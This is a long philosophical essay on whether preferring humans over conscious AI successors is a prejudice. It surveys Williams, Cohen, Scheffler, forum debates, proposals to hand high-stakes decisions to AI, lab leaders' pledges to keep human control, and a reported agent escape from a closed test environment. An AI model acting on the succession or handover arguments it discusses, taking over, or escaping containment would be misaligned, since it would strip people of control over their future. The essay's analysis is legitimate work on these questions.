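The best-known defence of preferring humans is Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice*. Williams finds it unsurprising that humans are important to us. He thinks critics of speciesism wrongly assume that anyone who puts humans first must also believe that humans are more important in some absolute sense, as Christians once did when they put the fate of mankind at the centre of God's concerns. Williams doesn't believe in this cosmic importance, but he also thinks people who feel crushed by the size of the universe are muddled, because they imagine we have failed a test of cosmic significance that doesn't exist.

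A critic can accept all this and still want a better reason than "she's one of us", which sounds like what a racist would say. Williams replies that racists and sexists have seldom tried to justify themselves by race or sex alone. They claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral, and people believed these false claims because they helped to keep the system going. The preference for humans doesn't rest on claims like these. If we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help for that reason alone, whatever their intelligence or morals.

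Williams also argues that we don't really justify preferring humans by the impressive things that only humans do. We have literature and insects don't, but it is hard to see what that has to do with our right to use insecticide. He thinks that saying the world is simply better for containing creatures with literature appeals to cosmic importance again. He makes the same objection to Singer's list of morally relevant traits. We value self-awareness and reason because we are creatures who have them, so "it's a person" has no more cosmic authority than "it's a human being".

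Williams also attacks the impartial observer that some utilitarians use as a model, a being who takes in everyone's suffering equally. He thinks that doing this for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone really guided by this model would annihilate the planet if they could. This argument is effective against people who care only about reducing suffering, but less so against Shiller, who also counts happiness.

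Much of Williams's case depends on the fact that animals can't ask us for a justification or argue with the one we give. He points out that the only question about animals is therefore how we should treat them, but a white man who thought the same about people of colour would already be prejudiced. An AI that can discuss Williams's essay can also ask why it counts for less, so this difference from racism doesn't apply to it.

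Williams anticipated the difficulty in a thought experiment about aliens. He imagines visitors who are kind, reasonable and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate and others would resist under a slogan like "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be making an ethical appeal to species loyalty, and that we already use this idea whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We never have to spell it out because no other creature on Earth can appeal to loyalty to its own species.

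He then supposes that the wise aliens conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. People who had given up all loyalty to their species might have to agree, and they couldn't rule out that any reluctance they felt was another selfish prejudice. He writes that the only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?"

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks impartial ethics could never lead somewhere so awful, but it isn't much of an argument for loyalty to our species. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university course notes, points out that people who say humans are *not* more important are also speaking from a human point of view. But if there is no cosmic judge, the preference for humans has no cosmic support either. The notes also ask why loyalty to our species should be acceptable when so many other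 group loyalties aren't.

### The honest racist

A racist could give up every false belief about other races, admit that they are as clever and decent as his own, and say only that he prefers his own people. His reason would then have the same form as "she's human". Few of us would think much better of him, and we would be alarmed if he asked us which side we were on. So the bad science used to defend racism can't be all that is wrong with it. *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, reports one of Julian Savulescu's complaints, that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is.

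One answer is that loyalty has limits. A mother may feed her own child before the neighbour's, but she may not steal the neighbour's food. Most of the evil racists have done involved stealing, enslaving and killing, which no ordinary loyalty permits. A moderate preference for humans wouldn't permit torturing a conscious AI either. Williams himself thinks caring about animals is part of being humane.

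In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander (2024) imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us all and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably have hopes and dreams. Alexander thinks we should still defeat them if we found a way, and bets that even Page would agree. He thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He explains this by appealing to rights to life, liberty and property, and argues that if the aliens mean to violate those rights, they aren't as superior as they believe. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace us by force.

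This answers Page if Musk reported him correctly. But it doesn't depend on partiality, since everyone has the right not to be murdered. It also has little bearing on succession by consent, where the honest racist has a close counterpart. Suppose a man wants his country's population to be white in 200 years. He would like white couples to have more children and other couples to have fewer, but he wouldn't harm or force anyone. Most people would still call this racist, even though the people he would rather not have around don't exist yet. Someone who wants the population of the year 2300 to be human rather than artificial has a preference with the same structure.

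Anyone who defends preferring humans has to say why species matters here when race does not. The most plausible reply is that races hardly differ in anything that matters, whereas an artificial successor might share none of our emotions, needs or ways of living together. A white supremacist who got to know the people he wanted to exclude would find that they love their children and joke about their bosses. We can't be sure of finding anything similar in a machine. I think this reply works, but it makes the shared way of life important rather than the species, so it gives no reason to exclude uploads, or AIs that really had become like us.

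### Keeping what we have

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different reason for holding on to humanity that doesn't mention species. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. Someone who owns a good painting needn't swap it for a slightly better one. She may value that particular painting, not merely how much beauty it contains. She may also value its connection to her, perhaps because her grandmother painted it. A review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* adds a third idea, that we should accept some things as given and not treat everything as material to shape. The review also notes that the bias isn't absolute.

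If humanity is valuable in this way, we could admit that successors would be better and still decline to make way for them. Whether we should decline depends on how strong the bias toward existing things is. In the earlier example, the same resources could support human lives worth 50 billion units of welfare or artificial lives worth 270 billion. If we treat the bias as a multiplier, humanity would have to count for more than 5.4 times its ordinary value for us to keep it. A bias that strong would be hard to justify, and a bigger artificial population would require an even stronger one.

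The comparison with racism comes up here too, since people have cherished all-white neighbourhoods as the particular places they were. Cohen's principle doesn't justify preserving the exclusion, because it protects only what has value, and exclusion has none, however fond of it people are. The neighbourhood's architecture and summer fair may be worth keeping, but neither depends on excluding anyone.

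A harder problem is that voluntary succession destroys no existing person, so a conservative has to say that humanity itself has value over and above its members. The principle of preserving existing valuable things would also apply to conscious AIs once they exist. If they ever took over, it would imply that they shouldn't bring us back.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three ways to explain the conservative intuition, finds problems with two, and prefers an "object-affecting" version. The name suggests a parallel with the view that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Destroying a painting would be bad for that painting, but failing to paint a better one would not be bad for anything. Applied to succession, such a view would favour existing beings over merely possible ones, but it would still require that humanity itself, and not only individual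 humans, can be harmed by ending.

### Scheffler's reasons

Samuel Scheffler uses thought experiments about an asteroid and universal infertility to suggest that many of our projects would lose their point if nobody came after us. In his 2018 book *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, he discusses our reasons to care about the people who will. One is self-interest, because our own lives go better if we can take part in things that will continue. Another is love of humanity. He also thinks that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last, so people who value music or scholarship have a reason to want future people to carry them on.

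Unlike Williams, Scheffler can explain why the preference matters even to someone who feels no tribal loyalty. A cancer researcher's work, for example, needs future patients to benefit from it. But many projects don't require human successors, so Danaher could use the same thought experiments to recommend artificial offspring. Only the appeal to love is clearly about humanity, and it would also apply to machines if people came to love them as much.

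A white nationalist might also despair at the thought that his descendants will be brown, and feel that his life's work was for nothing. We don't think his despair gives anyone much reason to arrange the future to suit him. Scheffler's defenders can answer that despair gives us a reason only when the thing at risk is worth caring about, which is true of a cure for cancer but not of racial purity. This seems right, but it means that attachment to humanity isn't enough to justify preferring humans. Someone still has to show that humanity is worth being attached to, apart from what successors could carry on.

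### The argument on the forums

Writers on internet forums about AI have recently defended the preference more bluntly. *It's OK to be biased towards humans* begins with artists who are losing work to image generators. Companies say an AI learns from pictures as a human does, so it should be free to use them as a human would. Artists reply that the AI doesn't really learn. The essay points out that both sides assume a machine with human-like abilities should be treated like a human. It rejects this assumption, arguing that an AI may well have some human-like properties but isn't human, and that putting humans first needs no further justification.

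The essay is most persuasive when it warns against basing human worth on a single trait such as intelligence. Anyone who does this must either hand over the planet once something more intelligent appears or keep denying that the machine is intelligent despite overwhelming evidence. But the essay's answer to the comparison with racism is weak. It says that racism and sexism are bad because they diminish the dignity of other *humans*, which assumes that only humans have that dignity. It also admits that what really matters is a set of "people-y qualities" that some animals have and friendly aliens might have, so favouring beings with those qualities is different from favouring humans.

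Several readers preferred to base moral concern on the capacity to suffer. In reply, one reader imagined an AI built to suffer unless it can take the Earth apart. Another imagined someone who, to get a policy passed, creates a trillion conscious kitten-girls who will all suffer terribly if it fails. This reader considered that moral blackmail, much like stuffing a ballot box. Creating such beings is a real problem for anyone who adds up suffering impartially, but that doesn't show that the kitten-girls' suffering wouldn't matter once they existed.

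*Why I am not a successionist*, by Nina Panickssery, makes a more careful case. She agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects to succession because she prefers her own kind, a preference she thinks biology has built into her. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her family to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she doesn't see why she should feel differently about her species. But she might accept editing her own genes one at a time until she resembled a remote descendant, provided she could reflect on each step and endorse it.

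One reader answered that he also has a built-in preference for hurting people who vigorously oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. So the fact that a preference is natural doesn't show that we should act on it. Another reader thought the comparison was unfair, because aggression sabotages our other goals and love of family mostly doesn't. The first reader replied that preferring humans does conflict with some of his goals, since he wants happiness and variety of every kind, and a world with no room for sentient AIs would have less of both.

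A further comment tried to settle the matter by dividing the universe between two characters. "Mundane Mandy" wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies. "Galaxy-brain Gavin" is impartial, thinks on an enormous scale and doesn't care what minds are made of. Mandy would get everything within a billion light years, and Gavin would get the rest, out to 45 billion. Gavin's share would have about 91,000 times the volume of Mandy's. If only the nearest 10 billion light years are within reach, as one reader suggested in reply, the ratio would be about 999.

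Mandy should be delighted with this, since she hardly cares about anything outside the solar system. But another reader pointed out that Mandy doesn't want to risk everything she has for a small chance of Gavin's utopia. Building the AI at all endangers her, because she and Gavin share a planet while it happens. Dividing up space also wouldn't settle some disagreements. Someone who hates factory farming won't be satisfied if one region of space is full of factory farms and another is full of vegans.

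Critics have found a more basic weakness in the appeal to personal preference. If we may pursue our own goals without justifying them to anyone, so may everyone else. The staff of AI companies would be entitled to build the most powerful systems they can, and the AI would be entitled to take over, because they too would be pursuing their own goals. The takeover could even happen without theft or violence, if people sold or delegated a little more to AI each year. A philosophy meant to protect humans from succession would then have given up its grounds for objecting to it.

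Panickssery's reply to a different reader contains the beginnings of an answer. She wouldn't expect you to prefer her family to yours, but she expects you both to want a world in which people may prefer their own families. This is a shared principle, not just a preference. Under it, everyone may favour their own within limits, and a company is wrong to gamble with other people's children. But the principle has to be open to anyone who can keep to it, so a conscious AI could invoke it too. It therefore supports coexistence much better than it supports a future for humans alone.

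### Whether anything could matter more than we do

The dispute so far is about whether humans may count for more than their moral equals. Page's critics might face a worse problem if some successors would be our moral superiors. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, asks whether a being could deserve priority over a human, as most people think a human does over a frog. Philosophers often say that humans have "full moral status", which makes it sound as if nothing could have more.

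Whether preferring humans is a prejudice depends partly on what gives us moral standing. If it is the capacity for pleasure and pain, a machine that could feel vastly more happiness than we do might count for vastly more. If it is rationality, as Kant thought, a being might outrank us by reasoning far better than we do. Others think our standing comes from our capacity to flourish in friendship, work, play and imagination, and a being could surpass us in those too.

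Schwitzgebel sees a problem with all three. We don't think that moody people, who feel more joy and more misery, matter more than calm ones, or that rational or creative people matter more than everyone else. It seems more plausible that everyone above some threshold matters equally. On this view a superhuman AI would be our equal, however far above the threshold it was. Williams makes a related point about Robert Nozick's argument that if we may eat animals because they are less clever than we are, much cleverer aliens may eat us. A meat-eater can reply that what matters is how much a cow understands, not how much less it understands than we do.

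The threshold doesn't remove every advantage of having stronger feelings. A utilitarian who counts everyone equally will still give the last aspirin to the person with the worse headache, and a machine with extremely intense feelings might always be in more pain. Schwitzgebel also allows that a big enough difference in degree might become a difference in kind.

His other two possibilities are stranger. A being might have a capacity that we lack and can't imagine, as a sea turtle can't imagine cryptocurrency, and might have a higher standing because of it. Anyone who thinks our own standing rests on several different things will find this hard to rule out, since we have no reason to believe we have everything that could give a being standing. It is also hard to act on, because we couldn't recognise the capacity if we met it.

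Finally, we might not know how to count AIs. An AI could split into a hundred copies and merge again later that day. If each person gets equal weight, it is unclear whether this AI should count as one person, a hundred, or something in between. If it counts as a hundred, it could outvote a small village whenever it chose to split, which is another version of the kitten-girl problem.

Even a being that outranked us would have no more right to take our place than a cleverer, kinder neighbour has to take our homes. The threshold view is the most attractive option, and it conflicts with both Page's and Musk's positions. On this view, a brilliant AI has no claim to win merely because it is the best, but any AI above the threshold is the equal of a human being.

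### What people say when asked

In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published an experimental version of Parfit's comparison between peace and two wars. They asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which gap was bigger. Parfit thought the gap between killing 80% and killing everyone was bigger. In the main version, only about 23% agreed with him.

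The share of people who found extinction uniquely bad rose to about 44% when the victims were zebras, and to about 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. When billions die, most people seem to focus on the deaths and give little thought to the lost future. A clear majority found extinction uniquely bad when they learned that it would prevent a utopia. The sterilisation case is the closest of these to voluntary succession, but nobody inherited the Earth in any of them, so the results don't show how people would judge a world that passed to contented machines.

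Polls about AI haven't filled the gap. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or none ever. This shows strong support for caution, but someone who wants that proof first could still welcome a successor once it was provided.

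In *Humans First* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and two colleagues ran six studies of speciesism with 2,217 participants. Most participants put humans before animals even when the animals had equal or more advanced mental capacities, so the preference doesn't just reflect a belief that humans are cleverer. Some thought that humans were worth more in an absolute sense. Many judged that members of any species should put their own kind first. This is close to Williams's view, and it would allow a conscious machine to put machines first.

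## Handing the future to AI while humans survive

Someone can prefer humans to any successor and still want AI to run the world, as Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. In a handover, also called a handoff, humans live on but leave the biggest decisions to AI. "True successionists" want AIs to take over even if humans die or lose out. "Handoverists" put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs, which reliably have the aims we want, might serve those interests better than human rulers do.

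Alexander describes several versions, from weak to strong. In the mildest, people still govern, but AI soldiers are loyal to democracy and would refuse to help with a coup. He thinks something like this may be necessary because, once machines do the work and the fighting, a would-be tyrant no longer needs human workers and soldiers to cooperate. In a stronger version, voters can elect an AI president. In another, each citizen has an AI delegate that learns her politics, negotiates with everyone else's delegates and votes as she would if she had thousands of hours to spare, though she can overrule it. In the strongest, which he titles "God", people build a godlike aligned AI and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

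### The case for morally reflective AIs

In the June 2026 essay that recommends handing off most high-stakes decisions, Bentham's Bulldog gives three reasons to expect AIs to decide better than we do. They could be more virtuous, because their makers can aim for virtue, whereas human evolution had no such aim. They could be far more intelligent. They could also be faster, which matters if new technology creates dangers more quickly than a parliament can debate them.

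He wants AIs that study moral philosophy and sometimes change their minds, rather than simply enforce the values of the 2020s, because he thinks moral mistakes do vastly more harm once a civilisation can settle the galaxy. One of his examples is population ethics. On the total view, a population is better the more welfare it contains. On a critical-level view, an extra life makes things better only if its welfare is above some level. Suppose that level is 2, and the same resources could support either a trillion people at welfare 1 or a billion people at welfare 10.

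| World | Score on the total view | Score on the critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion people at welfare 1 | 1,000 billion | −1,000 billion |
| A billion people at welfare 10 | 10 billion | 8 billion |

Choosing the smaller population loses 99% of the possible value if the total view is right, but choosing the larger one is a disaster if the critical-level view is right. Philosophers still disagree about which view is right, so anyone who locks in an answer now risks one of these outcomes.

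Bentham's Bulldog compares three kinds of future. An optimal world follows the correct values. A compromise world gives each reasonable moral theory a share of influence, like parties in a parliament. In an unguided world, nobody aims at either, and he expects this outcome if humans stay in charge. He guesses that the compromise world is worth less than a tenth as much as the optimal one, and the unguided world less than a tenth as much as the compromise.

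Suppose, in line with these guesses, that the optimal world is worth 100, the unguided world 1 and a failed handoff 0. Handing off immediately would then be better than permanent human control if it had more than a 1% chance of producing the optimal world, which sounds reckless. But research that raised the chance from 50% to 60% would add 10, or ten times the value of everything humans would achieve on their own. The same guesses therefore justify a great deal of caution, provided that waiting doesn't make a good handoff impossible.

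The numbers also depend on the assumption that value keeps growing as a civilisation puts more matter and energy to the best use. Someone who thinks a thousand varied, happy planets are nearly as good as a billion would rate the unguided world much closer to the optimum. Handoff might still seem sensible to that person, but it would no longer justify almost every possible sacrifice.

### What the AIs would have to show

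Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

- **Alignment:** strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, either from good behaviour when they had a real chance to misbehave or from inspecting how they work inside.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** a real interest in moral truth, and skill that philosophers would rate above that of the best humans.
- **No lock-in:** a willingness to revise their values when they meet new evidence.
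- **Coherence:** stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which he says current AIs lack.
- **Intelligence:** immense superiority to humans before they take over most decisions.
- **Testing:** success at smaller jobs, such as running a company, and then a period in which humans make the big decisions with AI advice.

Testing is the easiest of these to do, but an AI that runs a company well has only shown how it behaves while owners and courts can still remove it. A handoff removes that check, and the AI might then behave differently, as many generals have once they had the power to break the law.

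Philosophical aptitude is harder to judge. Bentham's Bulldog expects the right moral answers to look bizarre to us, so if an AI recommended something repellent, philosophers would struggle to tell a discovery from a mistake. People can check a machine's proof of a theorem they could never have proved themselves, but they have no comparable way to check a moral conclusion. He proposes asking the AI whether its conclusion is objectively true, once we have good evidence that it is a good philosopher. Getting that evidence raises the same difficulty, which he leaves to later essays.

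He also worries that whoever builds the AIs could use handoff to seize power. One of his remedies is requiring the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan before anyone follows it. This would help if one company had slipped its own interests into its system, but less if all the systems had picked up the same error from similar data and training.

### Votes for machines and morals we might hate

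An obvious objection to handoff is that it takes away people's say in their own future. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nearly all future minds will probably be digital, so keeping humans in charge would deny a say to far more beings. He would be happy for handoff to happen through ordinary politics, with digital minds gaining the vote and eventually outnumbering humans. But this would make Schwitzgebel's puzzle about an AI that splits into a hundred copies urgent, because if every copy could vote, whoever could afford the most computers could win elections by running more copies.

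He also doubts that democracy is valuable apart from the decisions it produces. We don't ask people who know nothing about cancer to vote on its treatment, and we already hand power to elected representatives. But voters can remove representatives, so he would like an early handoff to AI to be reversible too, through something like a constitutional convention. By the time people tried to take power back, though, AIs might control the courts and the army, and people could succeed only if the AIs let them.

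Reflective AIs might also conclude that the best future is one we would hate. Bentham's Bulldog points out that values will change a great deal anyway. We are glad the ancient Egyptians couldn't impose theirs on us for ever, and if nobody guides the change, the values that spread best will prevail. He adds that if there are moral truths, a wiser version of you would care about them, which gives you a reason to follow them now, just as you have a reason not to drink from a glass you don't realise is poisoned.

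The comparison with the glass is less helpful than it looks, because you avoid poison for the sake of something you already want, which is to live. Learning that morality required a galaxy of barely happy minds might not serve any of your aims, and you might reasonably wonder whether the philosophy was mistaken.

The most practical suggestion from Bentham's Bulldog is a deal much like the one between Mundane Mandy and Galaxy-brain Gavin, in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what happens everywhere else. But the AIs he recommends may be unusually bad partners. An AI that pursues whatever is objectively best will leave us the solar system only if it thinks keeping its promise is best, and an AI that keeps revising its values might change its mind about that. The deal would have to be an exception to the rule against lock-in. He seems willing to make that exception, but he would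 need to explain how to make the deal last.

### A wiser civilisation as the successor

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks of a worthy successor as a civilisation moving towards greater wisdom, not as a single entity, according to the summary of The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"* (2025), an interview with Faggella. He sees AI as a set of tools for becoming clearer thinkers and better philosophers. At the time, Carlsmith was an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, but he was speaking for himself. According to Forethought's *consciousness and competition*, he now works on the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so he has a professional interest in how such systems turn out.

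Bentham's Bulldog considers a similar arrangement, in which people stay in charge and consult AI, and accepts it only for a while. He compares it to giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, which wouldn't improve Carlsen's play. He thinks AI advisers might have prevented some of the worst mistakes of past societies, but he doubts they would have prevented them all, and he doesn't expect us to do much better.

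The historical point is strong, because people often know that something is wrong and do it anyway. The chess comparison is weaker, because both players agree on what counts as winning. A beginner shouldn't choose Carlsen's moves, but she can still decide whether she wants to play chess. People could likewise keep control over their civilisation's aims and leave most decisions about how to pursue them to AI, which seems closest to what Carlsmith has in mind. The danger is that they would get used to accepting the AI's advice. If a government followed every recommendation from its AI for fifty years, it would be hard to say that humans were still in charge, even if they signed every order.

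### Self-determination

The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even the hopeful plans leave people with very little to decide. She describes meeting someone at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He told her that he didn't want this, but that it was better than everyone dying and he couldn't see another option. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also finds no satisfying account of how people who had lost their work would remain useful to one another.

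Alexander answers this kind of worry by describing the state as a service provider. He thinks we should let robots make laws if they do it better than people, just as we should let them collect the rubbish if they do that better. He suspects that people who insist on a human ruler are moved by something like nationalism, the pleasure of seeing their own kind in charge.

But colonised peoples demanded independence not only because their rulers looked different, but also because they hadn't chosen those rulers and couldn't dismiss even the competent ones. An AI president who must stand for re-election, or a delegate whom people can overrule, would leave them a good deal of self-determination, while Alexander's "God" would leave them only as much as it chose to grant. Teslo's objection is therefore much stronger against Alexander's "God" than against the other plans, though a population that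 had lost its economic and military importance might find elections hard to defend.

Her question about consent applies to all of them. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites her estimate that 30–40% of people in AI safety support handover, and describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public. The estimate isn't a poll, but if it is roughly right, a small professional community is much keener on handover than the people who would have to live under it.

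### Whether coexistence would last

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, doubts that humans would survive a handoff for long. Torres distinguishes successors that extend us from successors that displace us. The first are humans who have enhanced their bodies, merged with machines or uploaded their minds. The second are AIs that people build from scratch and that take our place like an invasive species on an island. Torres thinks many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism only because they want the first kind of successor and want to become posthuman themselves.

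The distinction matters most to those who expect to be extended. Anyone who stays an ordinary human faces much the same question either way: why would the new rulers keep her around? Torres thinks they wouldn't, because humans would be useless to them in science, business and politics, and would go on using land and energy that the rulers could put to "better" purposes. If so, the coexistence view would lead to replacement, whatever its supporters intended.

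Torres's argument needs at least three further premises, because humans could be "useless and costly" without dying out. Retired people may produce nothing and use plenty of resources, but most societies don't get rid of them.

If successors compete hard enough, those who spare humans may lose out to those who don't. How much they lose depends on how they provide for humans. Suppose one group of AIs gives humans a tenth of its gains every year and so grows by 9% a year, while a rival that gives nothing grows by 10%. After a century the rival is about 2.5 times as large. But if the first group instead sets aside a tenth of its resources once, at the start, and then also grows by 10%, the rival stays only 11% larger. So a fixed human territory would be much easier to sustain than a permanent share of the AIs' gains. An agreement among the AIs to punish anyone who invaded that territory could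 remove even the 11% advantage. The danger would be greatest early on, while AIs still depended on the Earth and the human share was a large part of their resources.

Torres also assumes that humans couldn't hold on to their property. But being able to use someone's house better doesn't make it yours, as long as a court will enforce the owner's title. Humans could keep their property if AIs relied on the same law to settle their own disputes, so that robbing humans put everyone's holdings at risk, and if the forces that upheld the law were loyal to it. Even then, people could be ruined without any theft. They might sell their land a little at a time, or become unable to afford food because machines were bidding for the energy needed to produce it. To prevent this, humans would need a reserve that nobody could sell, and an income from the AI economy that didn't depend on work.

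The remaining premise is that the successors would value humans only for their usefulness. This might be false if the successors were carefully trained, or if they were descended from humans and remembered their human parents with affection. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports Musk's view that we will become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligence. Labradors are a fair counterexample to Torres, since millions of them live comfortably without having to work, although their owners decide whether they breed.

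General benevolence might not be enough to protect humans, either. Torres quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wondering whether humans are "too sad in some ways" to keep around. A kind successor that thought like Shiller could decide to give humans' resources to happier beings. Humans would be safer with successors that cared about them in particular, or that kept their promises even when breaking them would do more good.

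Torres is therefore wrong to think it obvious that we would die out, but right that good intentions wouldn't be enough, since kind successors could still lose to ruthless ones. Secure property rights would protect us even from successors who didn't care about us, but they need an enforcer that stays loyal for as long as humans hope to survive, and nobody has yet designed one.

### What Altman and Brockman promised

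In November 2026, the dispute over handoff reached the heads of the AI companies. Madison Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity should, in many cases, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Amodei argued that self-determination shouldn't be sacrificed for efficiency, and he distinguished governing people from jobs such as driving cars or designing drugs, which he thinks AI should often do.

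Five days later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president. They wrote that they would rather not build superintelligence if it meant giving up human control of the future, and that every leading lab should be ready to promise the same. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

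Altman and Brockman disagree with Bentham's Bulldog, who treats alignment as the main obstacle to handoff. In a passage quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, they warn that we might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond our understanding. They therefore have a reason to limit AI's capabilities even if alignment succeeds.

Taken literally, the promise rules out building superintelligence in order to put it in charge. It also commits OpenAI to abandoning superintelligence if there is no way to build it without surrendering control. But OpenAI can keep building as long as it believes a safe way exists, and the statement leaves that judgment to OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance,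 or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

There is some evidence that OpenAI will make sacrifices for safety. The company says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped its closed environment. But a temporary pause is a much smaller sacrifice than never building superintelligence, so it is weak evidence of whether the company would keep the larger promise.

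In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the companies reject handover because it is unpopular and a bad solution, but that they have no better plan for a world with superintelligence. The only less doomed alternative he knows of is not building superintelligence. Altman and Brockman say they would choose that alternative if they had to, but they haven't said what evidence would convince them that they had to.

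## Critiques of humanity as the default subject of risk

Those who promise to keep people in control of the future assume that "people" are the right group to protect, and that they are one group. Critics have attacked both assumptions. Some object that accounts of catastrophe put humans above all other life. Others object that writers say "humanity" when they mean a rich and powerful part of it. Some critics make both complaints, but the two can conflict. Someone worried about other species may blame humans as a whole for the damage, while someone who thinks "humanity" hides differences of power will reply that humans as a whole aren't responsible.

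### Humans among other forms of life

In Daniel Quinn's novel *Ishmael*, an anthropologist wandering the Earth half a billion years ago interviews a jellyfish. It gives him what it considers a strictly scientific history of the universe, in which stars and planets formed, microbes appeared, and life slowly grew more complex until the whole process reached its climax with jellyfish.

This story applies easily to existential risk. We may be the most sophisticated creatures so far, but the jellyfish could once have thought the same. People would probably not exist if an asteroid hadn't killed the dinosaurs. Similarly, if something with a richer mind could follow us, protecting humanity above all else might prevent it from emerging, and a world in which we died out and it flourished might count as a success.

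Evolution did not end with jellyfish, and we would be wrong to think it has ended with us. But that doesn't mean a species should make way for later ones. Jellyfish never did, and they are still here after half a billion years. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs helped our ancestors, but that gave the dinosaurs no reason to welcome it.

A better version of the complaint concerns existing species. *Is IR going extinct?*, an article about the study of international relations, sets talk of human extinction beside decades of evidence that the Earth may be entering a sixth mass extinction, which could threaten most forms of life. The literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods complain in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, that Bostrom's list of existential risks omits threats to animals. They are right that the field's definitions leave animals out. An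 event that wiped out half of all species but left human prospects intact would not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's, Ord's or Greaves's definitions. That is an odd result for anyone who claims to be impartial, but the remedy is to protect other species as well as our own.

Mark C. Taylor, in *After The Human*, goes further and argues for an AI that isn't centred on humans. Taylor, a professor of religion at Columbia University, thinks that organisms don't end at their skins and that termites and their nest, for instance, form a single organism. He has type 1 diabetes and depends on an AI-operated device on his belt. If bodies and minds already extend into technology, he argues, "artificial" intelligence is just the latest variety of life, and we should ask what it can do that we can't. He sees no reason to be preoccupied with aligning superintelligence with human values when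 those values are destroying the Earth.

Taylor's model for such an AI comes from the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger. In an ordinary neural network, engineers set the wiring in advance, and training changes only the strength of the connections. A brain grows its wiring step by step, and each step affects which genes become active next. Nobody could predict the finished brain from the genome without letting the brain grow. An AI that developed this way would be hard to predict, which Taylor accepts because he considers human control of nature and society an illusion.

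Taylor can trust his own device with his life only because it reliably does what he needs, which is a problem for this argument. He also moves too quickly from what humans do to what they value. Most people would like to keep the forests and a stable climate, and much of the damage comes from failing to act on those wishes. An AI that ignored human values would not adopt the values of frogs instead. The paperclip maximizer isn't centred on humans, and it would turn the rainforest into paperclips along with everything else. Taylor needs an AI that values more than humans, and humans would have to give it those values.

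The literary critic N. Katherine Hayles also describes humans and machines as symbionts, partners that live together and shape each other. In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), she treats cognition as something humans share with other living things and computers. But she has long rejected the idea that a mind could leave its body behind. *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) opens with her horror at a robot surgeon imagined by Moravec, which copies a patient's brain and throws the tissue away.

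Symbiosis is a poor argument for a future without humans because it requires both partners. Taylor writes that people and technologies can't exist apart. If that stayed true, AI could never outlive us. A machine civilisation that ran its own mines and power stations would no longer be in symbiosis with humans.

### Catastrophes as processes

Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, accepts that existential risks are serious but thinks the usual way of classifying them encourages bad habits. Bostrom's 2002 scheme sorts risks by scope and intensity, and a risk is existential only if it is both global and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer, for example, is global but "endurable", so Bostrom puts it in a lesser category.

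Burton draws on the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that the world consists of processes rather than lasting things. For Whitehead, what we call a thing, such as a molecule or a person, is a "nexus", a group of connected, brief occurrences. Burton applies this to disasters, arguing that an extinction would be the last stage of a nexus that had been forming for years, and that anyone who wants to prevent it should look for the earlier stages.

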